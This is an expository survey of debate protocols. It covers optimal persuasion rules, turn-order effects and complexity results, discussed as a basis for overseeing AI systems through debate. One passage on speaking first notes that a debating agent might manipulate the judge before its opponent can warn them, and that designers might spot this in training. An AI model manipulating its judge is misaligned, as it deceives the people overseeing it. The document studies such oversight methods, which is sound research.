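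Glazer and Rubinstein conclude that five mistakes is the minimum, but their proof miscounts some states in which the wrong side is certain to win as one and a half mistakes instead of one. A less symmetrical rule produces only four and a half. Under this rule, Bob's fact 2 beats Alice's 1, his 3 or 5 beats her 2, his 4 beats her 3, his 1 or 5 beats her 4, and any fact of his beats her 5. Alice wins wrongly in {1,2} and {3,4}, and each side wins half the time in {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {1,3,5} and {2,4,5}. The correct side always wins in the other states. This correction doesn't change which turn order is best.

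### One answers the other

If Bob hears Alice's argument before choosing his own, the following rule makes only three mistakes:

| Alice argues | Bob wins if he answers with | So Alice wins with this argument if she has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

The last column follows from the second because Bob gives a winning answer whenever he has one. If Alice argues 2, for example, she wins only if both 3 and 5 favour her.

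It is easy to check all 32 states. With no facts or only one, Alice loses, as she should. With exactly two, she wins wrongly in {1,2} and {3,4} and rightly loses in the other eight states. With exactly three, there are ten states to check:

- {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,2,5} contain 1 and 2, so she wins by arguing 1.
- {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} and {3,4,5} contain 3 and 4, so she wins by arguing 3.
- {2,3,5}, {2,4,5} and {1,4,5} appear in the last column themselves.
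- {1,3,5} is a mistake, because Bob can answer 1 with 2, and either 3 or 5 with 4.

With four or five facts, she must have both 1 and 2 or both 3 and 4, so she rightly wins.

No sequential rule makes fewer than three mistakes. Alice has five possible openings, and each wins if she has that fact and every fact that would answer it. An opening that wins on its own causes five mistakes. An opening that needs two facts causes one mistake and covers three of the ten three-fact states, while one that needs three facts causes no mistakes but covers only one state. If two openings need two facts each, they cover at most six of the ten states, and the other three openings cover at most three more. At least one state is left uncovered, which is also a mistake, so there are at least three in total. With only one two-fact opening there are at least four mistakes, and with none there are at least five.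 Three or more different winning pairs already cause three mistakes.

Bob's answer helps because the judge also learns from the answers he couldn't give. When Alice argues 2 and Bob can't answer with 3 or 5, the judge can conclude that three facts favour her, although she has proved only one. When Alice speaks alone, the judge learns about only two facts. According to Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, speaking in turn makes it easier for the debater with the right answer to corner the other. Two of the three mistakes favour Alice, who speaks first, so the order doesn't simply favour the last speaker.

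No simultaneous rule can produce as few as three mistakes. The number of mistakes under any simultaneous rule is the average of the numbers under two sequential rules with the same verdicts, one in which Bob answers Alice and one in which Alice answers Bob. Three mistakes would therefore require both sequential rules to be optimal. But under an optimal sequential rule, the debater who answers wins in at most eight of the 20 combinations of different facts. Bob and Alice could then win at most 16 combinations between them, which would leave at least four without a winner.

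Glazer and Rubinstein also considered letting Alice's first argument determine which debater makes the second one. The minimum is again three.

### The strength of an answer

The result of comparing two facts can depend on which comes first, even though all five facts carry equal weight and none is evidence about any other. In the table, neither 1 nor 3 is a good answer to the other, so Alice, who speaks first, wins with either against the other. By contrast, facts 4 and 5 each defeat the other when stated second.

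Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has some inconsistency of this kind. Consistency would require exactly one fact in each of the ten pairs to be a good answer to the other, which makes ten good answers. An optimal rule has at most eight, so in some pairs neither fact is a good answer to the other.

The inconsistency makes sense because Bob's answer also indicates what he couldn't say. If he answers 1 with 3, he is admitting that he doesn't have 2. So the same fact can be a good answer to one argument and a poor answer to another.

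To see whether people judge answers in this way, Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University some questions. In one, an opponent has shown that the level of education has fallen in Bangkok, and the student wants to show that it has risen in most capital cities. The student has equally solid evidence of a rise in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to present the evidence for only one of them. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of a separate group of 62 students chose Brussels.

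Because students might have thought that education in neighbouring countries changes together, another question concerned two television channels and an expert's reports on which was better on each weekday. The opponent cites Tuesday's report, and the student can answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. Of 58 students, about 69% chose Wednesday's. Glazer and Rubinstein later described a question about a band in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*. A friend praises the musician on the far left, and about 66% of students thought it more persuasive to criticise the musician next to him than the one fourth from the left.

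These surveys suggest that people expect an answer to be close to the argument it answers, and may take a distant answer as an admission that there was no closer one. They don't show that people follow the optimal rule, which isn't based on closeness. In the table, fact 4 has good answers in 2 and 5 but not in its neighbour 3. The students also said what they would argue, not what had persuaded them. Glazer and Rubinstein say that the idea needs more experimental research.

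### Rules that people can state

Nobody uses a rule like the one in the table. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this is because people state their rules in ordinary language. In their later paper, Glazer and Rubinstein worked out the best sequential rules for several limited vocabularies. In these examples, each fact concerns one of five people:

| What the rule can mention | A best rule | Mistakes |
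|---|---|---|
| Who stands next to whom in a line | Bob must answer with a neighbour of the person Alice named | 5 |
| Two couples and one single person | Alice must name a married person, and Bob must answer with that person's partner | 6 |
| A group of three and a group of two | Bob must answer with someone from the same group | 7 |
| A ranking | Bob must answer with someone of higher rank | 10 |

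Under the last rule, the judge in effect checks which side has the fact about the top-ranked person. If the rule can mention only the two groups, it is better not to let Bob speak, because asking Alice for two facts from the same group leads to four mistakes instead of seven. So letting Bob answer helps only if the rule is detailed enough to use his answer well. The organisers of an AI debate could give the judge a table, but they would have to know the possible arguments in advance.

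### The judge as a player

So far, the judge has followed a rule fixed before the debate. After hearing the arguments, however, a judge might prefer to break the rule, and debaters who expected this would argue differently. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore make the judge a third player, who chooses the verdict at the end and wants it to be right. They look for a sequential equilibrium, in which every player acts optimally at each point, given beliefs that are consistent with the other players' strategies.

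The three-mistake rule is still one of these equilibria. Alice opens with the first fact that Bob can't successfully answer, or with her first favourable fact if there is none. Bob gives his first successful answer, or his first favourable fact if he has none. Suppose Alice argues 1 and Bob answers 3. The judge infers that Bob doesn't have 2, so Alice has 1 and 2 and Bob has 3. Nobody has mentioned 4 or 5, which leaves four possible states. Alice deserves to win in three of them, so the judge has good reason to follow the rule and choose her. If Bob instead answers 2, five states remain and Alice deserves to win only in {1,3,5}, so choosing Bob is right with a probability of 80%.

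But there are other equilibria, including one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural. In it, Alice argues the first fact in her favour, and Bob answers with the next fact that favours him, or with his first favourable fact if none comes later. The judge treats any fact a debater skipped as favouring the opponent, then chooses the debater with more facts known to favour them, or Alice if there is a tie.

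The judge makes seven mistakes in this equilibrium. Whenever fact 1 favours Alice, she argues it and wins, because whatever Bob answers, the judge knows at least as many facts in her favour as in his. She wins wrongly in {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {1,5}. She also wins wrongly in {2,3} and loses wrongly in {2,4,5}. Reasonable players could settle on this equilibrium, and the judge would then make more than twice as many mistakes as necessary. A designer who can commit the judge to a rule avoids this problem.

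Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the judge never needs to break an optimal rule in any finite problem with one speaker where the judge either accepts or rejects a request. This can fail when there are three possible verdicts. Suppose state A has probability 0.4 and state B has probability 0.6. The speaker can present evidence a in either state, but evidence b only in state B. The judge can choose A, choose B or abstain. In both states, the speaker prefers A to B and B to abstaining. A correct choice is worth 1 to the judge, a wrong one −1, and abstaining 0.

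The best rule is to choose B after b and abstain after a. A speaker in state B then presents b, so the judge knows that a means state A and would rather choose A than abstain. But if the speaker expects that, they will present a in state B as well. The rule therefore works only if the judge can commit to abstaining after a. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* reports a later result by Sher that, even with more than two verdicts, the judge needs no such commitment if the judge's utility in each state is a concave function of the speaker's. Roughly, this means that as the verdict gets better for the speaker, the judge can't lose first and then gain. The example breaks this condition in state A, where the judge loses by moving from abstaining to B and gains by moving from B to A.

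### Claims and concessions

The mistakes disappear if Alice can make claims without proving them. Glazer and Rubinstein let her list three facts that she says favour her, and Bob wins if he proves that one of them favours him. If at least three facts do favour her, she lists three of them and Bob can't refute her. If fewer do, any list of three includes a false claim that Bob can expose. The judge always reaches the right answer and sees proof of at most one fact.

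This works because a single false claim is enough for Alice to lose. The limit of two arguments causes mistakes only because each argument has to be a proof. But the rule works only if Bob knows which claim is false and can prove that it is false.

Even without lies, a rule can avoid all mistakes if Alice can concede a fact to Bob. The rule again arranges the facts in a circle. If Alice argues a fact, Bob has to answer with one of the next two facts around the circle. If she concedes a fact, he can also answer with the one before it. For example, Alice can win in {1,3,4} by conceding 2, because Bob would then need 1, 3 or 4. Concessions give her ten possible openings instead of five, one for each of the ten ways to have exactly three facts. If she has fewer than three, Bob can always answer.

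Claims also give the judge something to check. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) considers a single speaker who makes claims to a listener who can check only one fact. In one example, there are three facts, and the speaker deserves to win if at least two are favourable. The listener asks the speaker to name two favourable facts and checks one of them at random. A speaker with exactly one favourable fact wrongly wins half the time. This situation arises in three of the eight possible states, so the expected number of mistakes across all eight is 1.5. Without randomness, the minimum is two. Checking at random helps because the speaker doesn't know which claim the listener will check, whereas a random verdict after the speaker has chosen the evidence doesn't help.

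### More facts and more arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein say they don't intend to provide a general theory of debate. They show that an answer's strength can depend on what it answers, and that speaking in turn can be best, but not that it always is. With three facts instead of five, for instance, the judge can just ask Alice for two and never make a mistake.

The example also counts every mistake equally, so awarding Bob the win when all five facts favour Alice is no worse than when only three do. A debate with few mistakes on average across states isn't necessarily truth-promoting in the sense of Kovařík and Carey, which requires the right outcome in every state. Most importantly for AI debate, both debaters in this model know everything relevant, and the judge can recognise a proof. The model doesn't include debaters who make plausible false arguments.

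*Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, by Chevaleyre and Maudet, studies larger numbers of facts, but with only one debater speaking. Its simulations use 21 facts. When the speaker could present three, a rule that split the facts into three groups and required three from the same group gave the wrong answer in 47% of states, barely better than tossing a coin. With seven groups of three, so that the speaker had to present a whole group, the error rate fell to 21%. When the speaker could present nine facts and the rule accepted about 100,000 randomly chosen sets of nine, the error rate was 8%. The paper leaves sequential debates for later work, so these results don't show whether an opponent's answer still helps with 21 facts.

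Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, let both sides present several pieces of evidence at once. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 200 historical periods, 40 contain an increase. One economist can find 32 supporting examples and the other only eight, but the politician has time for just four from each. Both can produce four, so counting examples doesn't help the politician decide.

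The solution is to make some sets of four examples count for more, regardless of their content. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets of four, and the other from only 70. Before the debate, the politician randomly marks about 0.45% of all possible sets for each economist. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and a coin toss made in advance decides which of two marked sets wins. The economist with more examples will have about 162 marked sets on average, while the other will usually have none. Even if the economist with fewer examples has a marked set, about half of the other's marked sets will beat it. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

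This rule requires each economist to know what evidence the other has. If they don't, the politician can rank all possible sets at random beforehand and let the higher-ranked set win. The weaker economist then has the highest-ranked set with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. As in the five-fact example, the judge learns from how easily each side can meet an arbitrary demand, even though all the evidence is equally good.

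Written out as a full table, such a rule for the minimum wage debate would have about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a debate has a rule with no mistakes is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their rules assume that the judge can commit to a verdict in advance and verify every example, and that the right side usually has far more evidence to choose from. If the wrong side can produce as many examples that pass the judge's checks, these rules do no better than a coin toss.

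## Who speaks first, last or at the same time

In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, letting Bob answer Alice helps because the judge follows a rule written for that order. Most judges will instead weigh what they hear, but order still matters because the debater who speaks second knows which statement they have to answer.

### The advantage of replying

Suppose Alice wants the judge to think that a claim is probably true, and Bob wants the opposite. Alice can say A or B, and Bob can say C or D. The judge then gives the claim one of these probabilities, whoever spoke first:

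| | Bob says C | Bob says D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Alice says B | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If Alice speaks first, Bob would answer A with C and B with D, so she says B and the judge ends at 0.3. If Bob speaks first, Alice would answer C with B and D with A, so he says C and the judge ends at 0.7. Speaking second is therefore worth 0.4 to Alice, even though the claim and the available statements are the same in both cases.

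Something similar holds for any such table. If φ(x, y) is the judge's final belief after Alice says x and Bob says y, then

max over x of (min over y of φ(x, y)) ≤ min over y of (max over x of φ(x, y))

The left side of the inequality is the result when Alice speaks first, and the right side is the result when Bob does. To see why the inequality holds, look at the cell where each debater makes the statement they would choose when speaking first, here B and C. Its number is at least as high as the left side, which is the lowest number in Alice's row, and no higher than the right side, which is the highest number in Bob's column. So speaking second never hurts, as long as the judge's belief depends only on what the debaters said. The two sides are equal if some cell is both the lowest in its row and the highest in its column.

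If Alice and Bob speak at the same time, both do best to randomise. Alice says A with probability 0.4, and Bob says C with probability 0.5. The judge's belief then averages 0.5 whatever Bob says, so Bob can't lower the average, and Alice can't raise it by changing her own probabilities.

### Order effects as a warning sign

Kovařík and Carey apply the inequality to feature debates. Let L be the judge's final belief when the debater who wants a low belief speaks second, and H the final belief when the other debater speaks second. In the restaurant example, L is 0.6 and H is 0.8. If the order is random, any answer from L to H is optimal.

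When both debaters give optimal answers, the one who argues second gains the distance between the two answers. Suppose the answers in the restaurant example are 0.65 and 0.75. If the debater who answered 0.75 argues second, the judge ends at 0.8. That debater receives the opponent's distance from 0.8 minus its own, or 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1. If the other debater argues second, the judge ends at 0.6, and that debater also gains 0.1. This last-mover advantage can be as large as H − L, or 0.2 here, when the answers are at opposite ends of the range.

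A large last-mover advantage means that optimal answers can be far from the truth. L and H are both optimal answers, and wherever the truth lies, at least one of them is (H − L)/2 or more away from it. The worst-case error is therefore at least half the largest possible last-mover advantage. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order changes the payoffs significantly, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. In the extreme case, each new argument completely convinces the judge, so L is 0 and H is 1.

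Designers can test for this problem without knowing the right answer. The debaters should argue for different answers, once in each order, because the problem won't show if they give the same answer. Irving and colleagues suggest a related check, asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. The debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end.

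However, even when the order of turns has no effect, the judge can be badly wrong if one side still has much more to say when the debate ends. Suppose the judge starts with even odds on a claim. One argument for the claim triples the odds, and each of four independent arguments against it halves them. If each side makes one argument, the odds end at 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%, in either order. All five arguments together would give odds of 3 to 16, or about 16%. Kovařík and Carey prove that the order never matters when the arguments are independent evidence in this sense, because each side presents its strongest arguments.

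### Stealing the opening strategy

Irving and colleagues give another argument for the second speaker's advantage in their game with images of handwritten digits. Each agent argues for a different digit, and they take turns revealing pixels to the judge. If Bob has a strategy that always wins when he goes first, he can also win going second by ignoring Alice's latest move on every turn.

Bob starts with his planned opening, as if Alice hadn't moved yet. After her second move, he plays his planned reply to her first move, and he stays one move behind until the end. The judge then sees the same pixels as if Bob had gone first, so Bob wins. If Alice has just revealed the pixel he planned to reveal, he can reveal any other pixel and treat that one as her move.

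Going second is at least as good for either agent because the judge looks only at which pixels are visible, not at who revealed them or when. Both agents also have the same pixels to choose from and the same number of turns, and no move restricts later ones. This argument doesn't establish how much better going second is. In the experiment, the honest agent and the liar each won more often when going second.

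Debates in ordinary language rarely meet these conditions. "Expedited service takes two weeks" is a good reply to the passport objection but makes little sense before it. A judge may also treat a late reply as a sign that Bob had no answer. Glazer and Rubinstein deliberately break the conditions with their three-mistake rule, under which the verdict can depend on which of two facts was presented first.

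### Four ways to correct for order

The simplest remedy is to choose the order at random, but this doesn't make any single debate less one-sided. In the table above, the judge's final probability is 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the order. If the judge declares Alice the winner whenever this probability is above one half, the second speaker always wins, so the verdict is no more informative than a coin toss.

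Random order still improves on a fixed one. Kovařík and Carey note that if debater 2 always argues second, it tosses a coin to choose between the answers L and H (0.6 and 0.8 in the restaurant example), while debater 1 gives answers that average to the midpoint. Debater 2 wins unless debater 1 gives the same answer, so the user never gets the true answer of 0.7. If the order is random, both debaters can answer 0.7 without losing anything, though they have no reason to prefer it to 0.6.

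Irving and colleagues also suggest letting both agents speak at the same time and hear each other's statements only before the next round. This treats the agents equally in every debate, but the researchers expect it to be noisier or harder to learn, because good play may require randomising. In the example, the average belief is 0.5, but each debate ends at 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8. Simultaneous speech also gives both agents a final statement that nobody can answer. Kovařík and Carey point out that debaters can make much bolder claims when they know that the opponent won't be able to respond.

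Another option is to hold two debates with the roles swapped and ask the judge which agent did better overall. The judge has to read and assess twice as much. But in the example, the judge would see one debate end at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, and could conclude that neither settled the question. For important questions, this seems worth the extra time.

The last remedy is a handicap, borrowed from Go, where the player who moves second gets 6.5 extra points, called komi, to offset the advantage of moving first. In the example, the handicap would go to the first speaker. Adding 0.2 to the judge's belief when Alice speaks first and subtracting 0.2 when Bob does gives 0.5 in both orders. Irving and colleagues note that a handicap needs graded scores or noisy verdicts. The right handicap also depends on the question, since this correction would create an order effect of 0.4 on a question that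 had none.

### When it helps to speak first

Kovařík and Carey mention that framing and anchoring could favour the first speaker in realistic debates. Framing influences which aspects of a question the judge considers, and anchoring pulls later estimates towards a number mentioned early. If Alice opens a debate about a building project by calling it a question of public safety, Bob may spend his turn explaining why cost matters. A language model judge may also be biased towards whoever speaks first or last.

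These effects make the judge's belief depend on the order of the statements as well as their content. A single table therefore no longer describes both orders, so the effects don't contradict the inequality. For example, suppose anchoring moves the final belief by s in the first speaker's favor. Alice then gets 0.3 + s if she goes first and 0.7 − s if she goes second, so going first is better for her if s is above 0.2. If s is exactly 0.2, the order makes no difference, but only because the judge's bias cancels the advantage of replying. A test that finds no order effect therefore doesn't rule out a biased judge.

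Speaking first may also help an agent manipulate the judge before its opponent can warn the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that designers might notice such attempts early in training if an agent suddenly starts winning every debate where it goes first.

### Advisers who can only talk

Economists have compared turn orders in models of cheap talk, in which statements don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them. *Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith, 1993) and *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) study two advisers who try to influence a third party's decision. These models are usually not zero-sum, because both advisers may dislike the same extreme decisions.

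Krishna and Morgan showed in another 2001 paper that two perfectly informed advisers who report at the same time can both tell the truth in equilibrium. This is possible because the advisers dislike some of the same decisions. In a simple example, the decision-maker wants to choose the number that matches the truth, the high adviser wants a number one above it, and the low adviser wants a number one below it. Both advisers care only about how close the decision is to what they want. If their reports agree, the decision-maker follows them.

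Now suppose the high adviser reports 6 and the low adviser reports 5. The decision-maker can't tell who lied but can choose 8, which leaves the liar worse off than honesty would have. If the truth is 5, the high adviser lied to get 6 and likes 8 less than the 5 an honest report would have produced. If the truth is 6, the low adviser lied to get 5 and likes 8 less than 6.

This threat doesn't work in a zero-sum debate where one side always wants a higher number and the other a lower one. The decision after this disagreement would have to be 5 or less to deter the high adviser from lying and 6 or more to deter the low adviser, and no number is both. Simultaneous reports alone therefore can't keep such debaters honest, so the judge needs something to check.

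Krishna and Morgan find that when two advisers each speak once, in turn, there is no equilibrium in which the decision-maker learns everything. Hearing the second adviser doesn't help the decision-maker if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposite biases, an extended debate that allows rebuttal can reveal the whole truth. So a poor result from one round of speaking in turn may be due to the lack of a rebuttal rather than the order.

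Order also matters when advisers can provide evidence. In Hu and Sobel (2019), *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure*, several experts know the same facts and choose which to reveal. If they choose simultaneously, there are typically several equilibria. Whenever there are, repeatedly removing strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse eliminates the equilibrium that the decision-maker likes best. One good equilibrium is therefore not enough reason for a designer to choose simultaneous speech, since the players may have reason to avoid that equilibrium.

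Li and Norman's *Sequential persuasion* studies advisers who commit in advance to how they will produce evidence, as a company might commit to a particular drug trial. It finds that advisers who act in turn can't produce a more informative equilibrium than advisers who act simultaneously. If there are only two possible states of the world, acting in turn is always less informative. Glazer and Rubinstein found the opposite for two arguments, but their debaters face a tight limit on what they can prove, and their judge commits to a rule that exploits the order of speaking.

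When advisers make commitments, the order in which they commit can matter separately from the order in which they speak. Su and Subramanian (2022), in *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders*, point out that the adviser who speaks last might commit first or last, and that the order of commitment can significantly change both advisers' strategies and payoffs. In AI debate, opening answers are also a kind of commitment, and agents can give them simultaneously even if they argue in turn.

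### An experiment with speech and silence

In *Rules of Debate*, Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008) tested in a laboratory whether turn order affects how much debaters say. They recruited 165 people, mostly undergraduates, for ten sessions of 20 rounds each. In every round, the computer put participants into groups of two senders and one receiver. The receiver had a "true number", equally likely to be 0 or 10, that nobody in the group knew. One sender wanted the receiver to choose 0, and the other wanted 10.

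Each sender could send their own number or an empty message. If the number matched the receiver's true number, the receiver learned that it did, much as a listener may recognise a convincing argument. Otherwise, the receiver learned only that the message didn't match. The receiver then chose a number from 0 to 10. Each sender earned 100 tokens minus the square of the distance between this choice and the number they wanted. The receiver earned 100 tokens minus the square of the distance between the choice and the true number.

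In half of the treatments, the receiver didn't know which sender had sent which message, so an unmatched message revealed nothing. A receiver who learned nothing did best to choose 5. A sender's average earnings then work out as follows:

| | The other sender speaks | The other sender stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Speak | 50 | 87.5 |
| Stay silent | 37.5 | 75 |

If the senders choose simultaneously, each does better by speaking, whatever the other does. Both therefore speak and earn an average of 50 each, although each would have earned 75 if both had stayed silent.

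Suppose instead that they take turns until neither wants to add anything. If one sender speaks and the message doesn't match, the other can reply and win the receiver over. Speaking first therefore earns an average of 50, less than the 75 from silence, so neither speaks. If one sender were guaranteed the last turn, that sender would break a silence to earn 87.5 instead of 75, so the other would do better to speak too. Dickson and colleagues analysed this rule in theory but didn't include it in the experiment.

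In the other treatments, the receiver knew which sender each message came from, so an unmatched message from the sender who wanted 10 showed that the true number was 0. Because any message revealed the truth, the theory predicted silence under both turn orders.

| Unmatched message | Turn order | Predicted rate of speaking | Actual rate, all rounds | Actual rate, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
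| Reveals nothing | Simultaneous | 100% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Reveals nothing | In turn, open-ended | 0% | 34.7% | 20.0% |
| Reveals the truth | Simultaneous | 0% | 33.3% | 13.0% |
| Reveals the truth | In turn, open-ended | 0% | 33.3% | 26.7% |

For the open-ended debates, the table counts only the first sender's opening choice. In these debates, each sender could send their number only once, and two empty messages in a row ended the debate, so that nobody could prolong it forever.

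The results match the predicted differences between the rules better than the predicted rates. When unmatched messages revealed nothing, people spoke about twice as often under the simultaneous rule as under the open-ended one, and the gap grew with experience. In the last five rounds, receivers got enough information to know their true number in 65.9% of the simultaneous debates and 42.5% of the open-ended ones. The chance to reply made debates less informative because it discouraged people from speaking.

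Senders also replied when it paid to. In the open-ended debates where unmatched messages revealed nothing, the second sender answered 90% of unmatched opening messages but only 12% of matched ones, when the receiver already knew the truth. Some participants said afterwards that they stayed silent out of fairness, because everyone would earn 75 tokens if both senders were silent. This may explain why senders chose silence a third of the time when they moved simultaneously, even though speaking paid better.

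Both senders benefit from silence because the game isn't zero-sum. Together they earn 150 tokens if the receiver chooses 5, but only 100 if the receiver chooses 0 or 10. If each sender instead lost 10 tokens for every unit of distance, their combined earnings would always be 100. Each would then earn 50 on average from either silence or a full exchange, so the threat of a reply would no longer be a reason to stay silent.

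## How many turns the debate lasts

The number of turns affects which questions a debate can settle. To work out how, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and each statement is short enough for the judge to read.

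### What each statement adds

Take a circuit with many switches and one lamp. Alice wants to show that the lamp will light, and Bob wants to show that it won't. Each extra statement lets the judge decide a harder kind of question:

| Statements | Question | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | With the switches set like this, does the lamp light? | The judge works through the circuit | P |
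| 1 | Does any setting light the lamp? | Alice gives a setting | NP |
| 2 | Can Alice set half the switches so that the lamp lights however Bob sets the rest? | Alice sets hers, then Bob sets his | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| n | The same, with n groups of switches | They set the groups in turn | Level n of the hierarchy |
| Grows with the question | The same, one switch at a time | They set the switches in turn | PSPACE |

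P is the class of yes-or-no questions that the judge can answer alone in polynomial time. NP also includes questions whose "yes" answers the judge can quickly check when given the right evidence. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, too many for the judge to try, but the judge only has to test the one Alice gives.

When Bob controls half the switches, Alice's statement is no longer enough. The judge knows how she set her 50 but would have to try about 10¹⁵ settings of Bob's 50 to be sure that none keeps the lamp dark. Bob does this search instead, and if he finds a setting that keeps it dark, the judge checks only that one. In symbols, the answer to question q is "yes" if Alice has a statement x such that, for every statement y by Bob, H(q, x, y) = 1, where H is the judge's verdict. A third statement would let Alice adjust to what Bob did.

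Irving and colleagues compare these levels to ways of training AI systems. Direct judgement corresponds to supervised learning, in which a system copies correct answers. One statement corresponds to reinforcement learning, in which a person only has to recognise a good solution. Longer debates correspond to training by playing games.

Nobody has proved that each level contains more questions than the one below, though most researchers expect it. If two neighbouring levels were the same, all higher levels would be the same too, and adding a fixed number of statements beyond that point would not allow debates to settle any more questions.

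A judge can't make up for fewer turns by reading more carefully, and doesn't need to read much. *Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) studies a judge who reads only a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate. The debaters have to encode their statements so that any cheating leaves traces throughout the text. A debate of k statements still decides exactly the problems in level k of the polynomial hierarchy. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) reports the matching result for PSPACE.

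There is also a limit to how many turns can be useful. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers debates in which each statement is one bit and the judge reads at most ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read. Such a debate never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds. If the judge reads at most ten bits, for example, there are at most 1,023 statements the judge could ever choose to read, so the debaters can skip any round that contains none of them. Alice's later statements might depend on Bob's reply in a skipped round, but she can imagine any reply and continue as if he had given it.

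### Why many turns reach PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Feigenbaum credits Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer with proving that debates with polynomially many turns decide exactly these questions.

One half of the proof shows that such debates can't decide anything beyond PSPACE. A computer can carry out the backward induction one line of argument at a time, recording each verdict and going back a step to try the next statement. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe this as a depth-first search. With ten possible statements at each of 100 turns, there are 10¹⁰⁰ debates, but the computer only needs to store the current line and the results found so far at each position along it.

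The other half shows that debates can decide every problem in PSPACE. A computer with 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ different states, so its computation can be far too long for the judge to read. But if Alice and Bob disagree about the result, each exchange can halve the part of the computation in dispute, so about 100 exchanges are enough to reach a single step that the judge can check. The same idea turns any question in PSPACE into a question about a circuit whose switches two players take turns setting.

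The number of turns still has to be polynomial. According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014), two-player games with a polynomial limit on moves are typically as hard as anything in PSPACE, while games without a limit generally require exponential time. A debate can't answer these harder questions by dropping the limit, because the judge wouldn't have time to read the whole debate.

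### Perfect players and a suitable judge

Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They prove that for any question in this class, one can choose a judge for whom the debate works, but the designer has much less choice when the judge is a person. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but whether people are above it is an open question.

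The theorem also assumes that the debaters always find the best statement, whereas debaters with limited computing power may miss it. Longer debates give them more chances to make a losing mistake. Suppose Alice should win, each of her statements is the right one with probability 99%, and a single wrong one loses her the debate. She wins about 95% of the time if she makes five statements, but only about 60% if she makes 50. So although an extra turn can make harder questions decidable in theory, it can also make debate less reliable in practice on easier questions that didn't need the extra turn.

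Bob doesn't always need to play perfectly. Feigenbaum describes games in which one player has unlimited computing power and the other chooses its moves by tossing coins. With polynomially many turns, these games also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, even if the judge must accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third of the time. The proof rewrites the question as arithmetic, so that a random challenge is likely to expose a false claim. This rewriting requires an explicit formula, and nobody has one for human judgment.

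### Questioning the debaters in private

So far, both debaters have heard everything. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that even one round can decide much harder questions if the judge exchanges private messages with each debater. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, summarise their results, which the table compares with open debate:

| | One statement from each debater | Number of statements grows with the question |
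|---|---|---|
| Both hear everything | Second level of the hierarchy | PSPACE |
| Private messages | PSPACE | EXP |

EXP is the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time, and it includes all of PSPACE. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian proved that private debates can decide everything in EXP, and Koller and Megiddo proved that these debates can't decide anything outside it. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) notes that the intermediate case, where the number of messages is fixed but larger than one question and one answer, was still unsolved.

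Privacy helps because a debater who doesn't know what the judge asked the other one can't safely lie about it. Kiwi and colleagues give an example in a related model, where Bob knows Alice's strategy. The judge has two questions for Alice but doesn't want her to adjust one answer to fit the other, so the judge asks her only one, chosen at random, and asks Bob how she would answer both. If Bob misreports either answer, the judge has at least a 50% chance of having asked Alice that question.

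Extra rounds can also reduce how much the debaters have to say. Kol and Raz let two debaters argue about the output of a circuit of size s and depth d, where depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. With r rounds, the parties exchange about d^(1/r) bits, times a factor that grows only as a power of log s. If d is one million, d^(1/r) is 1,000,000 for one round, 1,000 for two, 100 for three and 10 for six. The judge reaches the right answer with high probability if one debater is honest.

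Designers could easily keep two AI agents from seeing each other's messages. But these proofs also rely on a judge who asks carefully constructed random questions about an arithmetical version of the problem. In an ordinary argument, privacy would be a serious drawback, because Bob can't refute a statement he hasn't heard.

### One turn too few

The debates in PSPACE can be short because the debaters make claims and challenge them. In the feature debates of Kovařík and Carey, the debaters can only reveal facts, and the judge updates on each one, so even an easy question may need many turns.

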